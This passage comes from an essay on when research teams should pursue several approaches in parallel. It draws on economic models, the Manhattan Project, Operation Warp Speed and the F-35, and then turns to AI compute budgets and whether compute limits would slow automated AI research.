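The less likely each approach is to succeed, the more approaches are worth funding, until the chance is so low that none is worth trying. If success becomes ten times as valuable, or a trial costs a tenth as much, the best number of approaches rises by three when each has a 50 percent chance of success and by 45 when each has a 5 percent chance. Scherer's calculations also showed that the best number depends more on the value of success when success is unlikely.

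In machine learning, a team can often combine several useful changes, as in Sengupta's experiment. Successes beyond the first then add value too, which favors trying more approaches at once.

Funding several similar approaches is worth much less than funding several different ones. Suppose a team funds five approaches, each with a 40 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 92 percent. Now suppose that all five depend on the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that each has an 80 percent chance of working if the assumption is true. Each approach still has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is just under 50 percent, and funding a hundred of them would not raise it above 50 percent.

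Rival companies may choose similar approaches without communicating. Many of the possible ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. In the model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication is justified because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms can duplicate too much. Scherer notes that a company may instead fund fewer approaches than would be best for society, because an inventor seldom captures all the benefits of an invention.

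The last influence is how unevenly payoffs are distributed. Scherer simulated research as throwing darts at random at a board with 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few very large. A second hit on the same payoff earned nothing. Across 40 boards, the largest payoff on each board ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, profits were highest at 100 throws, the most he tried.

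The results for expensive throws are not reliable. At $8,000 a throw, 20 throws earned an average profit of $80,650, even though the average payoff per throw was only $7,032. Throws at that price should lose money on average, and Scherer says the 20-throw trials seem to have been lucky. If the results are this noisy after 40 repetitions of a simulation, a research manager with a handful of past projects can hardly tell whether funding several approaches at once was profitable.

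Scherer added up all the payoffs, as a company would if it sold every successful product. A team that keeps only the best result also gains more from running extra trials when payoffs are uneven. With normally distributed results, going from 16 trials to 100 raises the expected best by about 0.74 standard deviations. In Scherer's distribution, each standard deviation multiplies the payoff by ten, so the same increase in trials typically makes the best payoff five or six times as large. Tuning a learning rate resembles the normal case, because many settings near the best give almost the same loss. A search for new architectures may be closer to Scherer's.

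A manager has to estimate all these quantities and revise the estimates as work proceeds. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) studied actual projects and simulated the decision of whether to start or continue a second approach. Pursuing both approaches can produce better information for the final choice, keep options open, and protect the project if one does poorly. Abernathy and Rosenbloom concluded that managers can collect the economic data they need and that ignoring it is costly.

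### Testing a list of candidates

Nelson's designs succeed or fail independently. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, instead consider an engineer with a list of candidates, such as possible shapes for part of a lock. In the basic version, which Loch and colleagues set out in a 1999 draft, exactly one candidate is right, and a test shows for certain whether it is the one. Ruling out a candidate therefore makes all the others more likely. Each test costs $c$ and each round of waiting costs $d$. For $N$ equally likely candidates, the best number of rounds to plan is about

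$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{2Nc}{d}} - \frac{1}{2}$$

rounded down, but at least one. With 100 candidates and a round of waiting that costs as much as ten tests, the formula gives four rounds, which should have 40, 30, 20 and 10 tests. The engineer finds the answer after two rounds and 65 tests on average. Testing everything at once takes 100 tests, and testing one at a time takes about 50 of each.

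Hugging Face's small tests take a day and a half and cost about $720 each, so this example fits a project that loses $4,800 for every day of delay. If each day of delay cost $48,000, the team should test all 100 candidates at once, while at $480 a day it should plan 13 rounds.

Each round is smaller than the last here, but larger than the last in Scherer's six-period plan, because the plans have different aims. Scherer's plan minimizes cost before a deadline, with no benefit from finishing early. When every round of waiting costs money, the engineer should test a large share of the candidates right away, starting with the most likely if their chances differ.

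The formula also shows how better equipment changes the best plan. Cheaper tests favor larger rounds, while faster tests favor smaller ones because each result takes less time to arrive. A chip that trains twice as fast at the same hourly price halves both the price of a test and the wait for its result, so the best number of rounds stays the same and the whole project takes half as long.

The assumption that a test gives a certain answer rarely holds for machine-learning experiments. The published paper concludes that imperfect tests make parallel testing less attractive, but the draft concluded the opposite, on the grounds that noisy results teach less and are therefore less worth waiting for. The effect of noise evidently depends on how it is modeled. The draft also rules out testing the same candidate several times in one round, which machine-learning teams often do by repeating a run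 with different random seeds. A team improving a language model also seldom has exactly one right answer on its list, so a good result does not mean it should stop testing.

Loch and colleagues also show why it helps to be able to test parts of a design separately, using the classic example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trial and error takes about $5 \times 10^{19}$ attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, it takes about 500, and ten people with identical safes could each work on a different dial and need about 50 attempts each. Training settings can be tuned separately in this way if they barely affect one another, but not if they interact, as a learning rate and a data mixture can.

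### When important factors are unknown

All of these models assume that the team knows what could go wrong. *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) describes a project where the team did not, an ironmaking plant that Cleveland Cliffs and Lurgi began building in 1997. The companies had prepared detailed lists of risks, but hardly any of the listed problems occurred. Instead, each time the engineers fixed an unexpected problem, another appeared further along the process. Every attempt took days, because they had to cool the plant, remove the explosive hydrogen, make the change and reheat the plant. It did not work properly until March 2001. Building several identical plants would not have helped much, since all of them would have stopped at the same first problem.

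Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, simulated such projects to compare independent parallel trials, from which a team picks the best at the end, with trial-and-error learning, in which the team changes its plans and goals as it discovers new facts. The simulated team searches a landscape, where each point is a possible design and its height is the payoff, by making small changes to its design and keeping the improvements. In a complex project, the decisions affect one another, so the landscape has many peaks and a single search often gets stuck on a low one. Parallel searches from different starting points reach several peaks, and the best number of searches rises with complexity.

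The result can reverse if the team is unaware of some factors that affect the payoff. In a simple project, an overlooked factor doesn't change the right decision about a known one, but in a complex project it can change the best value of every known factor. The team then learns less from its trials about which design is best, so the best number of parallel trials may fall as complexity rises. Trial-and-error learning did better when there were unforeseen factors and the team could not test its designs under realistic conditions.

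Sommer, Loch and Dong's study of 58 startups in Shanghai supports part of this. Where unforeseen uncertainty was high, trial-and-error learning had the most potential, but parallel trials were better if the business was also complex and the founders could wait for true market results before choosing. The sample is small and comes from one city.

A machine-learning team that picks an architecture from small test runs chooses before seeing true performance. The simulation assumes the team knows nothing about the missing factors, which is too pessimistic when researchers already know that rankings can change with model size or training length, because they can include those factors in the next round of tests. They are less likely to anticipate a fault that appears only after weeks of training or only when people use the model. To see true results before choosing, the team would have to train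 several candidates at nearly full size, which costs far more than a broad set of small tests.

De Meyer and colleagues recommend that projects with important unknowns learn by trial and error first, and start parallel trials only once the main factors are reasonably clear. SkyPilot's research agent, for example, had to discover that its GPUs differed in speed before it could compare parallel runs fairly.

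## Parallel development in wartime and industry

The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, believed they had no time to learn by trial and error first, because Germany might already be ahead. They pursued several ways of making bomb material at once and started building the factories before finishing the research.

### Five ways to make bomb material

An atomic bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.72 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium had to come from a nuclear reactor, and nobody had yet built a working one.

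According to Scherer, US officials were supporting five approaches in May 1942 and expected each to cost about $100 million. Three separated uranium. Gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, the electromagnetic method bent beams of charged uranium with magnets, and the centrifuge spun the gas at high speed. The other two produced plutonium, one in a graphite reactor and the other in a heavy-water reactor. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, counts only four methods, apparently because it treats the two kinds of reactor as one. James Conant, a chemist who helped lead the project, argued against dropping any of them yet. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes his warning that "one may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

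The table shows what became of each method. The costs, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, run to the end of 1945.

| Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Supplied partly enriched uranium from early 1945 | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic | Completed the enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb | $478 million |
| Graphite reactors | Made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb | $390 million |
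| Heavy-water reactors | Remained a reserve option; the money went to plants making heavy water | $27 million |
| Centrifuge | Lost its place in the production plan in November 1942 | Not listed separately |
| Thermal diffusion, added in 1944 | Carried out the first step of enrichment | $16 million |

Together these plants cost $1.42 billion, three quarters of the project's total. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million. Trying several designs on paper and in the laboratory therefore cost much less than building a full-size factory for each production method.

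The leaders had hoped to avoid most of that expense. Vannevar Bush, who chaired the project's policy committee, explained in his December 1942 *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* that earlier cost estimates had assumed the program would narrow to one or two methods within six months. It had narrowed only to three, and the committee thought it unsafe to go further. Bush estimated $150 million for the diffusion plant and $100 million for the plutonium plant. Each ended up costing more than three times his estimate, although the later figures include running costs. His schedule was more accurate, with a good chance that bomb production would begin by the middle of 1945.

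### A ranking that kept changing

Leaders who tried to pick the best method early would have chosen differently depending on the month.

| Date | Judgment |
|---|---|
| July 1941 | British scientists recommend gaseous diffusion and dismiss the other methods |
| December 1941 | Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge look best |
| Fall 1942 | The electromagnetic method leads, and a committee considers relying on it alone |
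| November 1942 | Gaseous diffusion ranks behind the electromagnetic plant and the first reactor |
| December 1942 | A review puts gaseous diffusion first and doubts the electromagnetic method |
| Late summer 1943 | Gaseous diffusion becomes a supplier of material for the electromagnetic plant |
| Mid-1944 | Even the British give up on gaseous diffusion |
| April 1945 | The diffusion plant shows that it can produce the required amount |

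The British judgment comes from the history *The Manhattan Project*, the second entry is from Scherer, the last is from Lenfle, and the rest is from the Department of Energy.

If officials had committed to a single enrichment method in December 1941, they might have chosen the centrifuge, which was one of the two favorites. It kept breaking down from vibration in trial runs, and a full plant would have needed tens of thousands of machines. The policy committee cancelled the project on November 12, 1942. Limited research continued until the Army ended its support in January 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. Centrifuges now enrich most of the world's uranium, but the engineers of the 1940s could not have made them work before the war ended.

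Supporting several methods at once shortened the time spent choosing between them. The leaders went from five methods to three in about six months, without waiting for one to win. Building the plants then took as long as it would have with one method, or perhaps longer, because the sites competed for workers and equipment. Workers broke ground for the first reactor's water plant at Hanford, Washington, in August 1943, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium from Hanford in February 1945.

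### Building before testing

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saved time mainly by overlapping stages. The two main uranium plants went from the laboratory to full size without the usual pilot plant. When the first section of the electromagnetic plant started up in late 1943, its tanks leaked, its welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. Groves shut it down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second section did little better in January. The first four sections did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

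Some of that delay came from skipping a step that would also have taken months, so the overlap may still have saved time. The people working on plutonium were more cautious. The chemical company DuPont built a small reactor and separation plant in Tennessee, which scientists from the University of Chicago operated while DuPont built the large ones at Hanford. The small plant showed that one of the chemicals chosen for Hanford would not work in a later stage of purification, and the engineers switched to another before that stage opened.

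DuPont had also given the Hanford reactors more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary, an example of the "overdesign" that Bogus and colleagues describe. When the first reactor started in September 1944, it lost power after a few hours and shut down because the reaction produced xenon, which absorbs neutrons. Filling the spare channels with fuel gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon. Without them, DuPont would have had to rebuild a reactor that was already radioactive.

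### The plutonium gun and its backup

Los Alamos worked on two main bomb designs. In the gun design, an explosive charge fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In the implosion design, explosives around a plutonium core squeezed it from all sides. Engineers understood guns well, so J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, assigned most of the staff to the plutonium gun and a small group to implosion. A third group studied the hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

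In April 1944 the first plutonium from the Tennessee reactor reached Los Alamos. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. A gun could not bring two pieces of this plutonium together fast enough to keep the chain reaction from starting too early, so the bomb would fizzle. Work on the gun could not have revealed this before the reactor produced its first samples. On July 17 the leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun, and within two weeks Oppenheimer had moved most of the laboratory to implosion.

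When the laboratory stopped the work, Oppenheimer told Groves that the measurements were new and might be wrong, so for a month it would keep the people and equipment needed to restart it. This small precaution protected the project against a false result. A team that drops a training method after a few noisy runs faces the same risk.

A backup shortens the delay after a failure only by the amount of work already done on it. The small group had a valuable head start because it had already shown, with help from the mathematician John von Neumann, that faster implosions would be more even. But the remaining work still took most of the laboratory a year after the crisis, and the implosion bomb exploded in a test on July 16, 1945.

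The two materials were ready at almost the same time. The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and the plutonium bomb hit Nagasaki three days later. With hindsight, either route alone would have produced a first bomb at about the same time, so pursuing both hardly sped up the first bomb. Pursuing both did protect the project against the failure of one route, and it supplied more bombs. In August 1944 Groves expected only one uranium gun bomb by August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year.

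### Combining rival methods

By the spring of 1944, neither of the large enrichment plants was close to producing enough uranium. Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion, which separates uranium by heating one side of a column of liquid and cooling the other. The project had earlier set this method aside as too slow, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy and was building a plant with 100 columns. Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 columns, heated by steam from the gaseous diffusion plant's power station, and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running.

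Thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb, but the gaseous diffusion plant and then the electromagnetic plant enriched its product further. Even raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.72 to 0.9 percent lets the next plant process a fifth less material for the same amount of uranium-235. The methods also suited different stages. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account published in 1945, explains that equipment size and power use matter most at the start, where the amounts are large, while convenience and speed matter more near the end.

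Lenfle argues that economists overlooked part of how the Manhattan Project was run when they made it their standard example of parallel research. In models like Nelson's, a manager starts with a fixed set of competing approaches and eventually picks one. The project's leaders also moved staff between approaches, added one they had rejected, and used three competing approaches in sequence. Lenfle thinks the combination very probably saved the uranium bomb.

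The uranium enrichment plants could be combined because each took in uranium and put out uranium. Engineers could connect them without redesigning each process, although they did have to change the electromagnetic plant's tanks. The two bomb designs could not be connected this way, so they stayed separate. Similarly, in machine learning, changes to data and to an optimizer can often go into the same training run, but two complete architectures usually cannot.

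Running the Manhattan Project's approaches in parallel also required people who could see the whole project. Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few who could, because secrecy kept most scientists to their own part. The project had resources that few others will ever have, and by mid-1944 it was spending $100 million a month. In the Nuclear Museum's *James B. Conant's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Conant recalled that the plants were possible only because Groves obtained priority for workers and materials over many other important parts of the war effort. Pursuing several approaches at once therefore used people and materials that would otherwise have produced other weapons and equipment.

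### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get COVID-19 vaccines sooner. *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (Slaoui and Hepburn, 2020), written by two people who helped lead the program, describes the plan. They wanted two candidates from each of four *platforms*, or general ways of making a vaccine, so that a problem with one platform would not stop the program. The government ended up with six main candidates from three platforms.

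| Developer | Platform | US commitment by August 2020 | US emergency authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion | December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | July 13, 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | None |
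| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | None |

These commitments came to almost $11 billion and covered 800 million doses, more than the country could use if every vaccine worked. The whole program, which also paid for treatments, had a budget of about $18 billion by late 2020.

The authorization dates allow a rough estimate of how much time the rival candidates saved. If the government had supported only Moderna, the first authorization would have come a week later than it did. With only Johnson & Johnson, it would have come 11 weeks later, and with only Novavax, 19 months later. If the government had picked one of the six at random, it would have had a one-in-three chance of ending up with no authorized vaccine. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of supporting all six, since a single developer would have had more help, and AstraZeneca, whose vaccine other countries used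 widely, might have pressed harder for authorization if the United States had had no alternative. The candidates were also not fully independent, because all six trained the immune system to recognize the same protein on the virus. If that protein had been the wrong target, they would probably all have failed.

Overlapping the stages saved time even for the vaccines that succeeded. Moderna began its first human trial on March 16, its second on May 29, and its final trial, with 30,000 people, on July 27. The second and final trials each began after only early results from the one before. The first included a year of follow-up, so waiting for its complete results would have delayed the second until 2021. Factories also made doses during the final trials. Pfizer shipped its first doses two days after authorization, whereas a company that waited for authorization before expanding production would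 have needed months. Pfizer took no government money for development and paid for much of this early production itself, with the government's order guaranteeing a buyer.

A third source of speed was work done before the pandemic, which no amount of spending in May 2020 could have replaced. Researchers had spent years on mRNA and on related viruses, so Moderna could settle on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020.

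Some waiting remained no matter how much the government spent. Volunteers received two doses three or four weeks apart, and regulators wanted half of them followed for at least two months after the second. The final trials also had to continue until enough people caught the disease. Moderna's first analysis came after 95 infections, 16 weeks into the trial. A trial with a tenth as many volunteers would have needed about ten times as long to reach that number at the same infection rate. Enrolling more volunteers therefore shortened the wait for infections, but it could not shorten the two months of follow-up.

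Manufacturing was harder to speed up than testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March. Early production also caused waste. A Baltimore factory made the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines side by side, and material from one contaminated the other. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that problems at the company running the factory had led to the loss of almost 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. Still, the program was almost certainly worth its cost, because each month of delay would have led to many more deaths and cost far more than a billion dollars.

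### Nylon and other industrial searches

Companies more often try many options early in a project, when each one costs little. Scherer reports that in 1934 DuPont made 81 polyamide compounds while looking for a synthetic fiber and took five into further experiments. One became nylon. This resembles successive halving, but the later steps were still slow. DuPont had to find a cheap way to make the ingredients, learn to spin the fiber and build a factory, and nylon stockings did not go on sale across the United States until May 1940.

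Scherer gives two other examples of wide searches. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the electric lamp's filament, and a drug developer explored 367 molecules before finding a promising one to prevent transplant rejection. These numbers are totals, so we can't tell from them how many options people tried at the same time or how much waiting they avoided. Edison's laboratory, for example, could have tested its materials in a few large batches or in hundreds of small ones.

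Scherer acknowledges that nobody has systematic evidence of how widely companies use parallel approaches. The famous cases are also mostly successes. A less well-known case is the US program to build a nuclear-powered airplane, which supported rival engine designs by General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, after it had run for 15 years and cost about $1 billion, and no airplane ever flew on nuclear power. Developing two engines didn't solve the main difficulties, such as the weight of the radiation shielding, because they affected both designs. A fair estimate of how well parallel development works would have to count all such programs, including the failures, and nobody has made that count.

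### The F-35

Boeing and Lockheed Martin each built prototypes for what became the F-35 fighter, and the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin's design in 2001. This competition was close to what Nelson recommended. The trouble came from overlapping production with testing. The Pentagon ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, a few months after the first test flight, and kept ordering more as tests uncovered faults. In 2011, for example, the hook that stops the Navy's version on an aircraft carrier repeatedly failed to catch the cable, and engineers had to redesign it.

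In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013), the GAO reported that the Pentagon planned to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before it finished developmental flight testing. Program officials expected to spend about $900 million reworking the roughly 60 aircraft from the first four yearly contracts, or about $15 million each, and another $827 million on aircraft from the next six contracts. In 2012 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice".

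The $1.7 billion bill is only a few percent of what the aircraft cost and would have been reasonable for a fighter that arrived years sooner, but the F-35 was late. The Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in 2015, about five years later than originally planned. Operational testing ended only in 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, when Lockheed Martin had already delivered almost 1,000 aircraft.

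Buying vaccine doses early carried different risks from buying fighters early. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the government would have thrown the doses away and lost what it paid for them. It could not throw away fighters that cost more than $100 million each, so it had to fix every fault in the aircraft already in service as well as in the design. In the terms used for overlapping training stages, the information about the fighters settled slowly and late changes caused a lot of rework. Krishnan and his coauthors advise against a simple early start under those conditions.

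### Is the fastest program also the cheapest?

Scherer recalls that at a meeting in the early 1960s, General Bernard Schriever, who led the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted that the quickest way to develop a weapon was also the least expensive. Scherer thinks Schriever meant overhead. Managers, buildings and support staff cost money every month, whether or not a project makes progress, so a slow project spends more on them.

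A simple invented example shows when he would be right. Suppose overhead costs $2 million a month, and the extra staff, equipment and duplicated work needed to finish in $T$ months cost $72/T$ million. The total, in millions of dollars, is

$$C(T) = 2T + \frac{72}{T}$$

In this example, shortening the project from 12 months to six lowers its cost from $30 million to $24 million. Shortening it further raises the cost, to $30 million at three months and $40 million at two. Schriever's rule therefore holds only until the project is shortened to six months.

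Both sides of the argument can therefore be right about different projects. A program that moves slowly because decisions take months can save both time and money, but one that already works at full speed has to pay more for each month it saves, as the Manhattan Project did when it built several kinds of plant. Schriever's program also paid for duplication. While one company developed the Atlas missile, the Air Force hired another to develop the Titan, partly in case the Atlas failed, though both missiles worked.

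## How many parallel experiments compute budgets allow

An AI company that wants to run many experiments at once needs enough computing power for all of them. If it can spend $C$ on a round and each run costs $c$, its breadth is

$$N = \frac{C}{c}$$

The branching formula implies that the number of steps $N$ runs can cover grows only with the logarithm of $N$. When each result has three possible follow-ups, ten times the compute adds about 2.1 steps ($\log_3 10$).

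The table applies this to runs of four sizes. The largest is the final training run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours, or roughly $400 million. The larger of the two budgets is about what OpenAI spent on all its research and development (R&D) compute in 2024.

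| Run | Cost | Runs for $500 million | Steps covered | Runs for $5 billion | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's small test | $720 | 694,000 | 12 | 6.9 million | 14 |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | $100,000 | 5,000 | 8 | 50,000 | 10 |
| SmolLM3's main run | $700,000 | 714 | 6 | 7,100 | 8 |
| GPT-4.5's final run | $400 million | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |

The current experiment counts as the first step, so a company with $500 million can afford one run the size of GPT-4.5's and no follow-ups. Even with $5 billion, it could afford only 12 such runs, one fewer than it would need to cover three steps.

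For short runs, the number of chips is a tighter limit than money. Running 694,000 small tests at once would take 5.6 million GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, including those that served its users. Half of that capacity could run about 109,000 small tests at once, enough to cover 11 steps. Alternatively, it could run 13 runs the size of GPT-4.5's.

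As companies build data centers, the number of training runs of a given size that they can do in parallel grows quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could complete 23 runs a month at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Lee expected another site to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. If each result has three possible follow-ups, that increase raises the number of steps that can be run at once from three to five. But the largest runs are growing too, so the number of those a company can do in parallel may not increase.

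### How companies divide their compute

AI companies split their chips among experiments, the final training runs that produce released models, and serving users. They seldom publish the split, so most of the figures below are Epoch AI's estimates from press reports and stock-market filings.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share of R&D compute in final runs | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
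| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion (projected) | No estimate | About as much as R&D |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | No estimate | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | No estimate |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | No estimate |

The last two are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. At all three companies in the study, more than three quarters of R&D compute went to experiments, synthetic training data, and unreleased models. Outsiders can't tell how much of this went to experiments alone.

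The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments crash, wait for one another and leave chips idle more often than a final run does. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain, because about 40 percent of its final-run spending is a guess about one family of video models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

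Budgets have grown a lot since then. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If experiments stay the same size and keep the same share of the budget, and each result has three possible follow-ups, tripling the budget buys one more step of lookahead.

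A final run also occupies its chips for months. The chips that trained GPT-4.5 could instead have run about 640,000 of Hugging Face's small tests, in 80 successive rounds of nearly 8,000 each. Longer training times account for about a third of the growth in the compute used for the largest runs since 2018. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach the economic limit of about nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. After that, a bigger run will need better chips or more of them at once, and using more will leave fewer for other work during the run.

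### Testing small and promoting a few

Since breadth is cheap only at small scale, developers usually test many ideas on small models, promote the best to larger ones, and put the survivors into the final run. Here is an invented example with the costs used above:

| Stage | Ideas or runs | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 1,000 | $720 | $0.7 million |
| 8 billion parameters | 30 | $100,000 | $3 million |
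| One percent of the final run | 5 | $4 million | $20 million |
| Final run | 1 | $400 million | $400 million |

All the tests together use about 6 percent as much compute as the final run, and the five largest account for most of that. The procedure resembles successive halving, but the models grow at each stage, so a promoted idea usually has to start training again from scratch. However many ideas the team tests at once, it must also complete three rounds of tests, one after another, before the final run can start.

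The procedure can advance an idea whose benefit shrinks as models grow, as happened with several optimizers in the tests by Wen and colleagues. The team will notice that mistake at the next stage. It is less likely to notice when the procedure rejects an idea that works only in large models, because it may never look at that idea again.

A researcher in Forethought's 2024 interviews said that some techniques may fail at small scale and succeed at a larger one. The researcher's likely example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. Another possible example was generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

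Suppose ten of the thousand ideas in the example help only in runs that cost $4 million. Testing all thousand at that size to find them would cost $4 billion. It would be cheaper to reserve a few places in the later stages for ideas that failed the small test but that someone has good reason to think work only at larger sizes. The researcher in the interviews suggested looking for the smallest size at which a test is still informative. That size differs between ideas, and a team may have to run the larger test to learn it.

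### Would automated research run out of experiments?

The limit on large experiments matters most for the prediction of a software intelligence explosion. If AI systems could do all AI research, they might improve their own software, each better version would do research faster, and progress could accelerate sharply without new chips. There would no longer be a shortage of researchers, but the number of experiments they could run might still be limited.

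Tom Davidson sets out this objection at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), before arguing against it. In its precise form, the objection borrows a formula that economists use for factories:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is the amount of research work, and $\rho$ describes how well compute and research work can replace each other. $Y$, $K$ and $L$ all start at 1. If $\rho$ is negative and compute stays fixed, the pace can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$ times today's pace, even with unlimited research work.

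| $\rho$ | Maximum speedup | Speedup with 900 times the research work |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 0 | No limit | 30 |

A study of American manufacturing implies a value of −0.4, and Davidson reports that other economic estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15. With any of these values, progress would hit a ceiling and then slow as ideas became harder to find.

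The last column applies the formula to the 900-fold increase in thinking that Forethought's interviewees considered. Their guesses of a 2- to 20-fold speedup match values of $\rho$ from −1 to about −0.07, though only loosely, because compute kept growing in their scenario. Those values span nearly the whole disputed range, so the interviews don't help much in choosing one.

Davidson thinks the true value for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because the factory estimates are a poor guide. They come from situations where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, but the prediction extrapolates them over many factors of ten. They also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making workers better. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good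 as its best.

Research needs compute only to run experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. In the formula at the start of this section, $c$ falls while $C$ stays the same.

A skeptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest runs are informative enough. If each such experiment takes 1 percent of a company's compute, the company can run at most 100 at once, however many chips it has and however efficient its algorithms become. With three follow-ups per result, 100 runs cover four steps.

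Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of the total. Also, over the past decade the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. This is a good argument that near-frontier experiments have not been indispensable, but it is less conclusive about the future, because the number of researchers and small experiments also grew over that decade and may have made up for the shortage.

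Researchers can also get around the limit by choosing experiments better. By the branching formula, a company with 5,000 runs and three possible follow-ups per result can cover eight steps. If its researchers can reliably rule out one of the three in advance, the same runs cover 12. That adds four steps, twice as many as ten times the compute would add.

The researchers whom Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much could be gained by choosing experiments better. One thought that many people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much they could improve. Others expected large gains, for example from AI systems that have read the entire research literature. One suspected that a small share of experiments produces most of the value, in which case better selection would help a lot. They agreed more about small experiments, which are often limited more by the time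 people spend writing code than by compute.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some researchers saw compute as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, a skill needed to choose experiments better. The sample was not random. Invitations went to 182 people, and ten of the 25 interviewed came through personal contacts and recommendations.

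Davidson concludes that compute probably won't stop an explosion early on but could well stop it later. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone will multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year.

### Serial depth and coordination

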